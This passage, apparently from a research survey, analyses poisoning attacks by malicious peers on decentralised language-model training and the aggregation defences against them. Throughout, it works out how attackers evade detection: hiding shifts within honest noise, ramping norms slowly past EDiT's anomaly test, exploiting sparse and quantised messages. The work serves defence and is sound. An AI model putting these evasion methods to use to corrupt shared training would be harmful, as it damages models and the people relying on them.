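In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced the fixed shift with a search. Their attackers fix a direction $p$ and then find the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the malicious update within limits set by the honest ones. The min-max attack requires that it lie no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates lie from each other:

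$$\max_i\|\Delta_{\text{mal}}-\Delta_i\|\le\max_{i,j}\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\| .$$

The min-sum attack limits its total squared distance to the honest updates by the largest such total for any honest update:

$$\sum_i\|\Delta_{\text{mal}}-\Delta_i\|^2\le\max_i\sum_j\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2 .$$

Neither attack requires knowing the aggregation rule. The attackers set $p$ to the reversed average, its reversed signs or the negative standard deviations.

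Under the noise model, two honest updates lie about $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ apart, and each lies about $\sigma$ from the average. A shift perpendicular to the honest noise can therefore be as long as $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/h}$ for min-max and $\sigma\sqrt{1-1/h}$ for min-sum. With $h = 16$ honest peers, these limits are $1.03\,\sigma$ and $0.97\,\sigma$, both more than six times the $0.16\,\sigma$ limit from the first formula.

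The aggregate moves less than that. Four of 20 peers shift a plain average by about $0.2\,\sigma$. They shift the coordinate-wise median by about $0.31\,\sigma_k$ if they spread the displacement over all coordinates, and sending larger values would not push it farther. This median shift is still twice the shift from A Little Is Enough. By the earlier estimate, it would cancel 77% of the signal at a noise ratio of 3 and 98% at a ratio of 10.

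Experiments show the same ordering. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a CIFAR-10 classifier lost when 10 of 50 clients were malicious. The attackers knew the honest clients' gradients but not the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
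| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Hiding the honest gradients from the attackers helped little. Min-max then cost the trimmed mean 38.7 points instead of 41.6.

The choice of direction mattered much more. On handwritten digits with Krum, pushing against the honest average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while pushing against the signs of that average lowered it by 24.1 points. The first attack also backfired once, improving Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points on a dataset of shopping records. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this improvement to the regularising effect of small noise.

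### How later defences fared

These attacks stay within the error that the theorems behind the rules permit, so they don't disprove those theorems. Xie and colleagues say so explicitly, and the NeurIPS (2019) review of *A Little Is Enough* asked for a clarification that some of the defeated methods may still be robust in their original setting.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence, divide-and-conquer, that exploits the attackers' shared direction. It samples some of the coordinates, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes the updates that lie farthest along it, and averages the rest. On the CIFAR-10 classifier in the table, it cut the worst loss from 36.8 points to 6.1, even against an attack designed for it. When data differed between clients, its advantage was less general and was clearest against attackers who could not see the honest updates.

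Whether this would work on DiLoCo updates depends on the size of the shift. If $f$ peers share a shift of length $\gamma$, they add about $\gamma^2f(n-f)/n$ to the squared variation in that direction, while each honest peer's noise adds about $\sigma^2$ in a direction of its own. Four min-max attackers among 20 peers would add $3.4\,\sigma^2$ and be detectable. Four attackers using the first formula would add only $0.08\,\sigma^2$ and escape detection, but the final averaging would reduce their shift to about $0.04\,\sigma$, or 12% of the signal at a noise ratio of 3.

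*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that any aggregation rule that ignores which peer sent which update in earlier rounds keeps an error proportional to $\delta\sigma^2$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share, however long training runs. This applies to medians, trimmed means, Krum and Bulyan, even when every peer has the same data. The usual remedy is worker momentum, which *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes as the leading approach. Worker momentum combined with a form of clipping brought a CIFAR-10 classifier close to its accuracy without attackers under both 2019 attacks.

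Memory helps only if the same peers stay malicious. When the malicious identities change every round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those with memory. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* suggests registering participants in advance, which open training runs deliberately don't require.

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduced the Trapsetter attack, which lowered accuracy by a further 8 to 10% compared with earlier attacks, and warns against regarding existing defences as secure. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) combine worker momentum with a robust rule, then normalise each model update to a fixed length. Their method held up better than momentum without normalisation, including under A Little Is Enough with $z=1$. Their digit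 classifier had three malicious workers among 20, for which the formula permits a $z$ of only 0.07. The proof still leaves an error floor of $4\kappa\zeta$ from differences between the peers' data.

### Do larger updates make hiding easier?

A DiLoCo pseudo-gradient carries more honest noise than a single gradient, so an attacker can hide a larger push in it, but longer rounds give the attacker fewer chances to push. By the earlier scaling argument for peers with the same data, the pushes of an attacker who stays within $z$ standard deviations of the honest noise add up to at most $zN\tau/\sqrt H$ over $N$ inner steps. Honest progress over those steps does not depend on $H$ in this model, so the attacker's share of the movement falls as rounds get longer.

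Client drift weakens the argument. If each peer's data add a constant personal bias of length $D$ to every step, the hidden total becomes

$$zN\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{H}+D^2}.$$

The first term shrinks with longer rounds and the second doesn't. The table uses $D=0.1\,\tau$ and a run of 30,000 inner steps.

| $H$ | Rounds | Hidden shift per round, same data | Hidden total, same data | Hidden total, different data |
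|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 18% | 21% |
| 100 | 300 | 10 | 10% | 14% |
| 500 | 60 | 22 | 4.5% | 11% |

Beyond $H=\tau^2/D^2$, which is 100 steps here, longer rounds add little protection. A constant bias can only stop the total from falling as $H$ grows. The total rises with $H$ only if the spread grows faster than $H$, which can happen when peers drift towards different low-loss regions. Nobody has measured how fast the spread grows in that case.

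When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made the clients' data less alike, every attack they tested did more damage. Their clients sent one gradient per round, so the experiments did not test whether longer rounds add to this effect.

The stage of training also matters. Xie and colleagues point out that the true gradient approaches zero as a model converges while the noise remains, so a shift of fixed size relative to the noise eventually exceeds the gradient. The near-zero cosines in the Streaming DiLoCo runs suggest that language-model training may be in this vulnerable state much of the time.

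### The missing experiment

Literature searches found no controlled attack on language-model training with DiLoCo or SparseLoCo. The searches covered DeMo less well, so it is less certain whether such an attack exists for DeMo.

None of the nearest experiments measures what attackers can achieve against pseudo-gradient aggregation in language-model training. Bolatov and colleagues trained a small character-level GPT under attack, and Malinovsky and colleagues did the same with a 38-million-parameter language model, but in both cases the peers exchanged momentum after every step. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* tested its clipping rule with 1, 2, 8 and 32 local steps on handwritten digits, but without an attacker. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning of language models, where peers don't aggregate gradients. The live SparseLoCo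 run was open to anyone and rewarded peers based purely on an analysis of their compressed pseudo-gradients. It may well have had real attackers, but their effect can't be measured because nobody knows which peers were malicious.

The 178-million-parameter set-up of Horoi and colleagues would be a practical starting point, since it needs only about 3.6 billion training tokens. Its eight peers are too few, because the first formula gives a maximum shift of zero when two of eight peers are malicious. An informative test would use about 20 peers, with zero, four or eight attackers, and vary $H$ from 1 to 500 while keeping the total number of inner steps fixed. It would run once with shared data and once with clustered data, and record both the final loss and how far the model moves in the attackers' direction. The outer learning rate would need retuning for each aggregation rule, because otherwise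 a badly tuned defence could look like a successful attack.

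## Clipping, normalising and filtering by size

The Covenant-72B run, the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter Templar-1B run and Ant Group's EDiT system all control the length (norm) of updates instead of using medians or Krum, partly for efficiency. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, which describes Templar-1B, says that many of the more sophisticated methods add significant overhead or slow convergence. Computing the norms of $n$ updates of $d$ parameters takes only about $dn$ operations. Controlling the norm also stops the crudest attack, in which one enormous message overwrites the average. A check on length alone won't catch an attack that hides within the honest spread, because its messages are of ordinary length.

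### Dropping the longest updates

*Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2019) sorts the updates by norm, discards a fixed share with the largest norms and averages the rest. The discarded share must be at least as large as the malicious share. In the earlier five-peer example, the honest norms are 0.22, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and the malicious one is 4.1, so discarding the update with the largest norm recovers the honest average exactly.

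The server has to compute the norms itself, because a malicious peer could report a small norm and send a large vector.

Ghosh and colleagues prove the same error rate for their method as for the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean when the number of parameters $d$ is fixed. But their bound grows with $d^2$, so it is too loose to be useful for a language model. They tested the method on linear regression and a small network for classifying handwritten digits, with one gradient per exchange.

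The filter can also help the attackers. Suppose four of 20 peers are malicious and send updates slightly shorter than the honest ones. A filter that drops the four longest updates then removes four honest updates, and the malicious share of the average rises from 20% to 25%.

Clipping shortens long updates instead of discarding them. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this keeps malicious updates in the average, and that clipping can also shorten honest updates when nobody is attacking.

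### Centered clipping

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* clips each update's distance from a chosen centre $v$, not its distance from zero. With radius $C$, the new aggregate is

$$v' = v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\Delta_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|\Delta_i-v\|}\right).$$

By default, $v$ is the previous round's aggregate and the server applies the formula once. Each peer can move the result by at most $C/n$, so four malicious peers among 20 can move it by at most $0.2\,C$.

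Unlike a median, centered clipping keeps some contribution from every peer. In one experiment without attackers, each class of handwritten digit was half as common as the one before. Krum and both kinds of median learned only the two most common classes and stopped at 75% accuracy, but centered clipping was unaffected. Keeping every peer's contribution should help with language data, where many useful words are rare.

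The robustness theorem covers a malicious share $\delta$ of up to 10%. Its proof sets the radius to

$$C^2=\frac{4(1-\delta)}{\sqrt3\,\delta}\left(4\rho^2+\tfrac43B^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the typical distance between two honest updates and $B$ bounds the centre's typical distance from the honest mean. With $\delta=0.1$ and $B=\rho$, the radius is about $10.5\,\rho$. Two malicious peers among 20 could then move the aggregate by about $\rho$. In the earlier noise model with a cosine of 0.1 between honest peers, that is more than four times the length of the shared signal. An operator would want a much tighter radius than the proof uses.

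The choice of centre probably matters little for DiLoCo. In the same noise model, an honest update lies 3.16 signal lengths from zero and, if the signal has not changed, 3.09 from the previous average of 16 updates. Centring on that average therefore allows a clipping radius only 2% smaller. Centred clipping was designed for worker momentum, which changes slowly, so the previous aggregate is a much better guess there.

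A tight radius also has a side effect. If every update lies at about the same distance $D$ from the centre and $C<D$, the formula becomes

$$v'=\left(1-\frac CD\right)v+\frac CD\,\bar\Delta .$$

With $C=D/2$, half of the previous aggregate, including any malicious shift in it, carries over into the next one. The clip therefore acts as a second momentum on top of DiLoCo's outer momentum.

In the experiments, workers trained image classifiers and exchanged gradients or momentum at every step. On CIFAR-10, with five or 11 of the 25 workers malicious, centered clipping did best in almost every test. Its accuracy stayed stable across clipping radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. However, a radius of 1,000 would probably seldom clip anything, so this is weak evidence that the radius is easy to choose.

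### Letting the updates set the threshold

*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robust rule loses its $(f,\kappa)$-robustness if updates are first clipped to any fixed length. For example, suppose all honest updates are identical and twice as long as the threshold. Their spread is zero, so a robust rule must return their common value exactly, but after clipping it returns a vector half as long.

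Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), takes the threshold from the updates themselves. With $f$ malicious peers among $n$, it computes

$$k=\left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n}\right\rfloor$$

and shortens the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest. With four malicious peers among 20, it shortens the six longest to the length of the seventh. A robust rule then combines the results. Because $k$ is at least $f$, the threshold cannot exceed the longest honest update, and neither can the final aggregate. The price is an increase in the rule's proven coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most $\kappa+2f/(n-2f)$.

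Fixed thresholds were hard to choose even in small experiments. With 15 workers whose data differed greatly, a threshold of 2 worked better against three attackers than the others tested, but accuracy fell below 50% against four. The same threshold worked when attackers reversed their gradients but failed when they trained on wrong labels.

ARC matched or beat the best fixed threshold throughout. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst of five attacks. Every case used nearest-neighbour mixing, with one malicious worker among 17.

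| Data | Rule | No clipping | ARC | Averaging, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Different | Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
| Very different | Trimmed mean | 40.7% | 60.5% | 70% |
| Very different | Geometric median | 16.0% | 60.0% | 70% |

ARC made little difference when workers had more similar data and few were malicious. A DiLoCo run whose peers all draw from one dataset resembles that case more closely. ARC's gain also depended on good initial parameters, and on handwritten digits it disappeared when Allouah and colleagues multiplied those parameters by five.

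### Why a fixed radius goes out of date

Honest pseudo-gradients change length during a run and between runs, which makes a fixed radius harder to maintain for DiLoCo than for single gradients.

In a simple model of a round, raising the number of local steps from $H=30$ to $H=500$ would make honest updates about 4 times longer if noise dominates and about 17 times longer if bias dominates. A clipping radius tuned at 30 steps would then severely shrink every honest peer's update.

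The length of an AdamW step is proportional to the inner learning rate. In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues raised this rate over the first 1,500 inner steps (50 rounds) and later lowered it from 0.00012 to 0.000012. They also held it flat for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run, and in the final phase they raised it again before a rapid decay. If honest norms followed the rate, a fixed clipping radius chosen to fit honest updates at the peak rate would let a malicious peer send updates ten times as long as honest ones by the end of the main decay.

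Lidin and colleagues also cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled. The outer learning rate is applied after aggregation, so lowering it doesn't change the right clipping radius for that round, but it reduces the damage a clipped update can do.

A limit on the norm of the whole update lets an attacker concentrate the full permitted norm in one layer. Covenant-72B has 80 layers, so if honest updates had the same norm in every layer, the attacker could exceed the honest norm in its chosen layer by a factor of $\sqrt{80}\approx 9$. Separate limits for each layer prevent this, but they can change an honest update's overall direction by shrinking it more in some layers than in others.

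ARC and scaling to the median norm both set their scale from the current round, so they adapt to changes in $H$ and the learning rate without retuning. Neither accounts for differences between layers unless the operator applies it to each layer separately.

### EDiT's pseudo-gradient penalty

*EDiT* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of controls on pseudo-gradient length, designed for language models trained with many local steps. The controls are meant to prevent sudden jumps in the loss caused by low-quality text. A large data-parallel batch dilutes bad text, but a DiLoCo peer uses a smaller batch, so bad text can skew its updates for a whole round.

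EDiT keeps DiLoCo's inner and outer optimizers, here with $H=128$. It treats each module of the model, such as a layer, separately and applies three controls:

1. **Anomaly test.** For each peer, EDiT keeps a moving average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the norm $G$. It excludes the peer's update if $z=(G-\mu)/s$ exceeds 3. Each new norm has a weight of 0.02 in the moving average, which gives the test a memory of about 50 rounds. An initial period collects statistics without excluding anyone. If every peer fails, the module returns to its last shared parameters.
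2. **Weighting.** Each remaining peer $i$ gets the weight $e^{-G_i}/\sum_j e^{-G_j}$, so longer updates count for less.
3. **Final clip.** If the weighted average is longer than 10, EDiT shortens it to 10.

Cheng and colleagues tested these controls by removing them while training on Ant Group's own dataset, whose quality varies more than that of the public one they also used. Removing any one control made training less stable and worsened validation perplexity. Without all three, perplexity spiked clearly and moved well away from the data-parallel baseline. They also tracked the loss of eight peers, which all spiked together under DiLoCo and recovered slowly. Under EDiT, individual peers recovered quickly, and returning to the last shared parameters worked even when all eight had gone wrong.

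The final models differed less. On the company's dataset, a one-billion-parameter model averaged 35.0% across eight public benchmarks with EDiT and 34.6% with both DiLoCo and data parallelism. On the public dataset, it averaged 44.8% with EDiT, 44.0% with DiLoCo and 44.6% with data parallelism. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling Team's technical report, Ant Group later adopted EDiT for its Ling models, the largest of which has 290 billion parameters.

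All of this evidence is about bad data rather than malicious peers, who can adapt to the defence. The weaknesses below follow from EDiT's formulas, but none of these sources tested them.

**A slow ramp passes the test.** A peer's own norms determine what counts as normal for it. If the norm grows by a constant fraction $g$ per round and each new value has weight $a$ in the moving average, the score settles at

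$$z=\frac{1}{1-a}\sqrt{1+\frac{2g+g^2}{a}} .$$

With $a=0.02$, this stays below 3 for any growth rate up to 7.4% per round. Growth has to start more slowly, because the standard deviation is still small at first. If a peer's norm has varied by 5% and then grows by 1% per round, the score peaks at about 2.5 and settles at about 1.4, while the norm doubles every 70 rounds.

**The test can also exclude honest peers.** EDiT does not update the moving average when a peer fails the test. If a change in the learning-rate schedule makes every honest norm jump and stay high, the averages cannot adjust, and honest peers could keep failing. An operator would have to reset the statistics whenever the schedule changes sharply.

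**Shorter updates get larger weights.** This partly offsets the ramp. A peer's influence on the average is its norm times its weight, which is proportional to $Ge^{-G}$ as long as the other peers hold most of the total weight. This is largest at $G=1$, so increasing $G$ further reduces the peer's influence.

But 1 is an absolute number, and honest norms may be far from it. The table gives the best choice for one attacker among eight peers when the seven honest peers have equal norms.

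| Honest norm | Attacker's best norm | Attacker's weight | Attacker's pull | One honest peer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 5% | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 11% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 84% | 5.4 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the attacker dominates the average by sending a shorter update than everyone else. The anomaly test does not prevent this because it excludes only unusually long updates. Norms well above 1 are plausible. For example, a layer's update has a norm of 5.5 if each of its 30 million parameters moves by 0.001, which is about 5% of the distance that 128 full AdamW steps would cover at a learning rate of 0.00015. Dividing every norm by the current median before computing the weights would remove this dependence on scale.

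### Giving every peer the same length

In Templar-1B, the run that used DeMo with untrusted peers, the aggregator divided each peer's compressed message by its norm before averaging, so all messages had length 1. Without this step, a peer could have dominated the average, and therefore the signs, by sending a message with a very large norm, even though DeMo's final sign step limited the size of the model update. Loss-based scoring would eventually have removed that peer, but a single bad message could have damaged the model first.

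Normalising assumes that honest peers' pseudo-gradients have similar norms, which is reasonable when peers train on random samples of the same data. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* reports that normalising greatly reduced the effect of malicious or faulty peers and did not affect convergence in simulations where all peers cooperated. The evidence of protection comes from practical experience, not a controlled attack, so it doesn't measure how much protection normalising provides.

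Covenant-72B instead scales submissions relative to their median norm. SparseLoCo has no sign step, so the length of the averaged update determines how far the model moves. The median preserves information about the submissions' length and is hard to manipulate. If four of 20 peers send enormous updates, the median still lies between the norms of two honest peers' updates.

Unlike clipping, normalising stretches short updates to full length, which can give them too much influence on the average. Suppose a peer in a DiLoCo run takes three inner steps instead of 30, and the updates of honest peers that complete the round have a cosine similarity of 0.1. In the simple model of a round, the short peer's normalised update contains about a third as much of the shared signal as an honest one but gets the same weight. Plain averaging or clipping would leave the update short and therefore mostly harmless.

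### Normalising the combined update

Bolatov and colleagues instead normalise the combined momentum $v$, so that every step has length $\gamma_t$:

$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}-\gamma_t\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

An attacker can then affect the direction of the step but not its length. On handwritten digits, with three of 20 workers reversing their gradients, this method reached about 86% accuracy, while momentum without normalisation reached at most 82%. When attackers trained on wrong labels instead, all methods did about equally well.

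The language-model test used a GPT with 0.4 million parameters that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. Three of the 20 workers were again malicious, and each worker had its own stretch of the text. Perplexity started above 60 and fell to roughly 10 to 12 with every method. Normalised momentum reached 10.1 to 10.7 across three attacks and three robust rules, and was best or competitive in most cases.

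These workers took no local steps, and applying the method to DiLoCo would create another problem. When honest pseudo-gradients nearly cancel, their average is short and the model moves little. Normalising would scale up what remains to full length, including the attackers' contribution.

### Four identical updates among twenty

Even if every update has the same length, malicious peers can gain influence by all pushing in the same direction. Suppose 20 peers send updates of length 1. The 16 honest updates are perpendicular to each other, so their sum has length $\sqrt{16}=4$. The four malicious updates are identical, so their sum also has length 4. After division by 20, each group contributes a vector of length 0.2 to the average, so the four malicious peers have as much influence as the 16 honest ones combined.

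In general, $f$ identical updates match $h$ perpendicular ones when $f=\sqrt h$. Larger groups are therefore vulnerable to a smaller fraction of malicious peers. For example, ten malicious peers could match 100 honest ones.

Honest updates usually share some signal. If every pair of unit-length honest updates has cosine $c$, the shared part of each has length $\sqrt c$, and 16 of them contribute $0.8\sqrt c$ to an average over 20 updates.

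| Cosine between honest peers | Total honest contribution | Signal in it | Malicious contribution | Malicious ÷ signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | No signal |

The malicious push can also keep the same direction from round to round, unlike the noise in honest updates. Clipping has the same limit if its radius equals the norm of the honest updates. A shorter radius doesn't help, because it shrinks honest and malicious updates equally.

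As with A Little Is Enough, identical updates are evidence of an attack, and adding independent noise to hide the similarity weakens the attackers' combined push. If their updates keep unit length but their pairwise cosine drops from 1 to $q$, the push falls from 0.2 to $0.2\sqrt q$. Matching the honest peers' cosine of 0.1 leaves a push of 0.063, a quarter of the honest signal, which is no more than the attackers' share of the peers would give them.

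A limit on similarity could therefore restrict attackers more than any limit on length. It would work poorly with methods such as MT-DAO, whose honest peers agree closely, and it would need a margin for chance and for peers with similar data. If honest peers have a similarity of 0.1 and the limit is 0.3, four attackers could still produce a push 43% as strong as the honest signal.

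## Sparse and quantised updates

Clipping and normalising treat an update as a single vector. SparseLoCo and DeMo peers send only a small fraction of that vector's entries, and each peer chooses which ones. For most parameters, a robust rule therefore receives at most one value.

### How SparseLoCo builds a message

Sarfi and colleagues cut each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 parameters and each one-dimensional tensor into runs of 4,096. Either way, a full chunk has 4,096 coordinates. After its $H$ inner steps, peer $i$ does the following:

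1. It shrinks its error buffer $e_i$ by a factor $\beta_e=0.95$ and adds the new pseudo-gradient.
2. In each chunk, it selects the $k$ entries with the largest absolute value and rounds them to two bits each.
3. It sends these values with their positions, and subtracts what it sent from the buffer.

$$u_i^{(t)}=\beta_e\,e_i^{(t-1)}+\Delta_i^{(t)},\qquad \hat\Delta_i^{(t)}=Q\big(\mathrm{Top}_k(u_i^{(t)})\big),\qquad e_i^{(t)}=u_i^{(t)}-\hat\Delta_i^{(t)}$$

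The messages are then averaged over all peers, so a coordinate that a peer did not send counts as zero. The buffer also replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum.

Suppose a peer has the pseudo-gradient $(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.2)$ in every round for a chunk of four parameters, with $k=1$. Ignoring rounding, the peer first sends 0.5 for the first parameter and keeps $(0,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.2)$ in its buffer. In the next round, the buffer multiplied by 0.95 plus the new pseudo-gradient is $(0.5,\ 0.585,\ 0.195,\ -0.39)$, so the peer sends 0.585 for the second parameter.

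Covenant-72B used $k=64$, keeping 64 of the 4,096 values in each chunk, a density of 1.56%. Each kept value takes 12 bits for its position and two for its size, so a chunk takes 896 bits. At 32 bits per parameter, the full chunk would take 131,072 bits, which gives the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report.

In language-model tests without attackers, this compression reduces quality only slightly. With 512 million parameters, eight peers and $H=15$, Sarfi and colleagues measured a loss of 2.74 at Covenant-72B's density and 2.70 at 3.12%, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for data-parallel AdamW. Longer rounds need denser messages. At $H=100$, the loss was 3.02 at a density of 1.56% and 2.82 at 25%.

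### Why the median is zero almost everywhere

Suppose 20 peers each send 64 of the 4,096 coordinates in a chunk and choose independently. The chance that a given coordinate receives nothing is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{64}{4096}\right)^{20}=\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{20}\approx 0.73 .$$

Exactly one peer sends a value for 23.2% of coordinates, two peers for 3.5%, and three or more for 0.36%. So 86% of the coordinates that receive any value depend on a single peer.

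A coordinate-wise median over all 20 peers is non-zero only where at least ten of them send values with the same sign. The chance that at least ten peers choose a given coordinate is about $1.4\times10^{-13}$. In a model with 72 billion parameters, the expected number of such coordinates is 0.01, so the median would stop training. A trimmed mean that drops four values from each end is hardly better, because at least five peers must send a value for a coordinate, and only about one coordinate in 80,000 has that many.

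Distance-based rules fail for a related reason. *FedREP* (Yang, Wang and Li, 2023) derives the expected squared distance between two sparsified updates. A coordinate that both peers send adds the squared difference between their values, while a coordinate that only one peer sends adds the square of that peer's value. This extra distance disappears only if all honest peers send the same coordinates.

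For example, if 19 honest messages have length 1 and no coordinates in common, any two of them have a squared distance of 2. A malicious message of all zeros has a squared distance of 1 from each of them. With $f=4$, the original Krum scores each message by adding up its squared distances to the 14 nearest others, so the all-zero message scores 14 and an honest one scores $1+13\times2=27$. The version of Krum used earlier counts one more neighbour, giving scores of 15 and 29. In both versions the all-zero message has the lowest score, so Krum selects it and the model does not move.

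No more sophisticated rule can guarantee a better result in this example. The average of the 19 honest messages has a squared length of 1/19, and their spread is 18/19. With one malicious peer among 20, the smallest possible $\kappa$ is 1/18, which allows a squared error of 1/19. The error can therefore be as large as the honest average, which is no better than always returning zero.

### What a malicious peer gains

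A malicious peer that picks its coordinates at random would be the only sender for about 47 of its 64 coordinates in each chunk. If it reads the honest uploads first, it can choose 64 that nobody else has sent. Values at coordinates that only it sends still get a weight of one twentieth, as in a dense average, but there are no honest values to compare them with.

Honest peers may also be slow to undo the damage. If the malicious change raises the loss, their later pseudo-gradients will push back, but each peer sends a correction only once it ranks among the 64 largest entries in its chunk. The decay factor limits what can build up while it waits. A correction of constant size $g$ per round can grow to at most

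$$\frac{g}{1-0.95}=20\,g .$$

Without noise, corrections smaller than one twentieth of the chunk's sending threshold are never sent from the buffer. An attacker could therefore shift parameters with little resistance in directions where the loss changes slowly. This follows from the algorithm, but no experiment has measured it.

### How much overlap would change

Honest peers probably do not choose which entries to send independently, because some parameters may have large updates for everyone. The overlap between their choices seems to be unpublished, but Sarfi and colleagues give indirect evidence. In a DiLoCo variant with dense messages, each peer kept its own momentum buffer and removed the largest entries after every exchange. Over the first 20 rounds, these buffers had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with a shared reference buffer.

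If that reference resembles the average of eight buffers, the cosine between two buffers is about 0.5. For normally distributed values, when one peer sends a coordinate, a given other peer would then also send it about 12% of the time. At a cosine of 0.1 the chance is 2%, close to the 1.6% expected if peers chose independently.

The table uses a simple model in which each of the 20 peers picks 64 coordinates at random from the same smaller set. The last column assumes that all senders agree on the sign.

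| Coordinates in the set | Chance that another peer sends the same one | Share of the chunk that receives anything | Of these, from one peer only | Of these, median not zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.6% | 27% | 86% | 0% |
| 512 | 12.5% | 12% | 21% | under 0.01% |
| 256 | 25% | 6% | 2% | 1.4% |
| 128 | 50% | 3% | under 0.01% | 59% |

Moderate overlap in what honest peers send would greatly reduce the number of coordinates with a single honest sender, but it would not make the median usable. A malicious peer could still choose coordinates outside the common set, though this would be conspicuous because honest peers would rarely be the only senders at a coordinate. Operators who keep old messages could measure the overlap without new training.

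### Other ways to combine sparse messages

An aggregator could take the average or median of each coordinate over only the peers that sent a value for it. If the only value sent is malicious, it then gets full weight instead of one twentieth. A median needs at least three senders for the honest peers to outvote one attacker, and if peers choose coordinates independently, only 1.3% of the updated coordinates have that many.

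Peers could vote on the sign of each coordinate, but if only one peer sends a coordinate, that peer alone decides its sign. Requiring at least three senders per coordinate prevents this but discards 98.7% of the updated coordinates. If every peer instead voted on every parameter, each would send 4,096 bits per chunk, 4.6 times as many as in SparseLoCo.

Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, use a shared random mask, so all peers send the same randomly chosen coordinates. A median then has 20 values at every coordinate sent. Peers can generate the mask from a common seed, so they don't need to send positions, and 64 two-bit values take 128 bits.

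The drawback of a random mask is that it ignores which entries are large. In Sarfi and colleagues' language-model tests, random selection gave a loss of 3.05 at a density of 1.56%, compared with 2.74 for selecting the largest entries. Sending four times as many random coordinates, a density of 6.25%, lowered the loss only to 2.93.

In Yang and colleagues' consensus sparsification, each peer proposes its largest coordinates, the server announces the union of these proposals, and every peer then sends its values for the whole union. Yang and colleagues prove that this never increases the expected squared distance between honest updates. Malicious peers can still propose useless coordinates, but they can no longer be the only senders for any coordinate.

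If 20 SparseLoCo peers each independently proposed 64 coordinates per chunk, the union would contain about 1,107 coordinates. Each peer would send about 2,980 bits of positions and values per chunk, 3.3 times the present message, and every round would need a second exchange. With three proposals per peer, the messages would be much smaller than SparseLoCo's, but each peer would have far less influence over which coordinates are sent. A median could also discard the large value that led a peer to propose a coordinate if the other peers' values there are small.

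### Two-bit values and the sender's scale

In SparseLoCo, each two-bit code selects one of four numbers from a table that the peer itself supplies, so the codes don't tightly limit what a peer can send. For each tensor, the quantiser computes the mean and standard deviation of the selected values. It divides the range within six standard deviations of the mean into four equal bins, and the table stores the average of the values in each bin.

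The selected entries are large and can have either sign, so most should fall into the two middle bins. An honest message is then roughly a list of signs, with one typical size for positive values and another for negative ones. Sarfi and colleagues found that two-bit values left the loss at 2.70, the same as without quantisation, but one-bit values raised it to 4.79.

A malicious peer can write any four numbers into its table. Scaling whole messages to the median norm limits each message's norm but not how it is distributed across parameters. At Covenant-72B's density, a peer sends about 1.05 million values for a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns. If each honest value has size 1, an honest message for that matrix has norm 1,024. A malicious peer can reach the same norm by sending 1,024 for one parameter and zero for the rest. After averaging over 20 peers, that parameter moves by 51 times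 the size of a typical honest value.

An aggregator could reject any table with an entry larger than, say, six times the typical size of the values in the message. The attacker could still concentrate the same length on one thirty-sixth of the coordinates. The limit would need testing on honest messages because they sometimes contain outliers.

### Error feedback as private state

An honest SparseLoCo message combines pseudo-gradients from the current round and earlier ones. Suppose two peers both have a pseudo-gradient of 1 for some parameter in every round. If one peer last sent that parameter five rounds ago, it now sends 4.5, while a peer that last sent it 50 rounds ago sends 18.5. A robust rule therefore receives values that differ by a factor of four, even though the peers' pseudo-gradients are the same.

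With a density of 1/64, a peer sends each coordinate once every 64 rounds on average. By then, the current round supplies only about 5% of the weight in the buffer. A checker who reproduced the current round exactly still could not confirm the value sent, and a malicious peer could invent a buffer as easily as an optimizer state.

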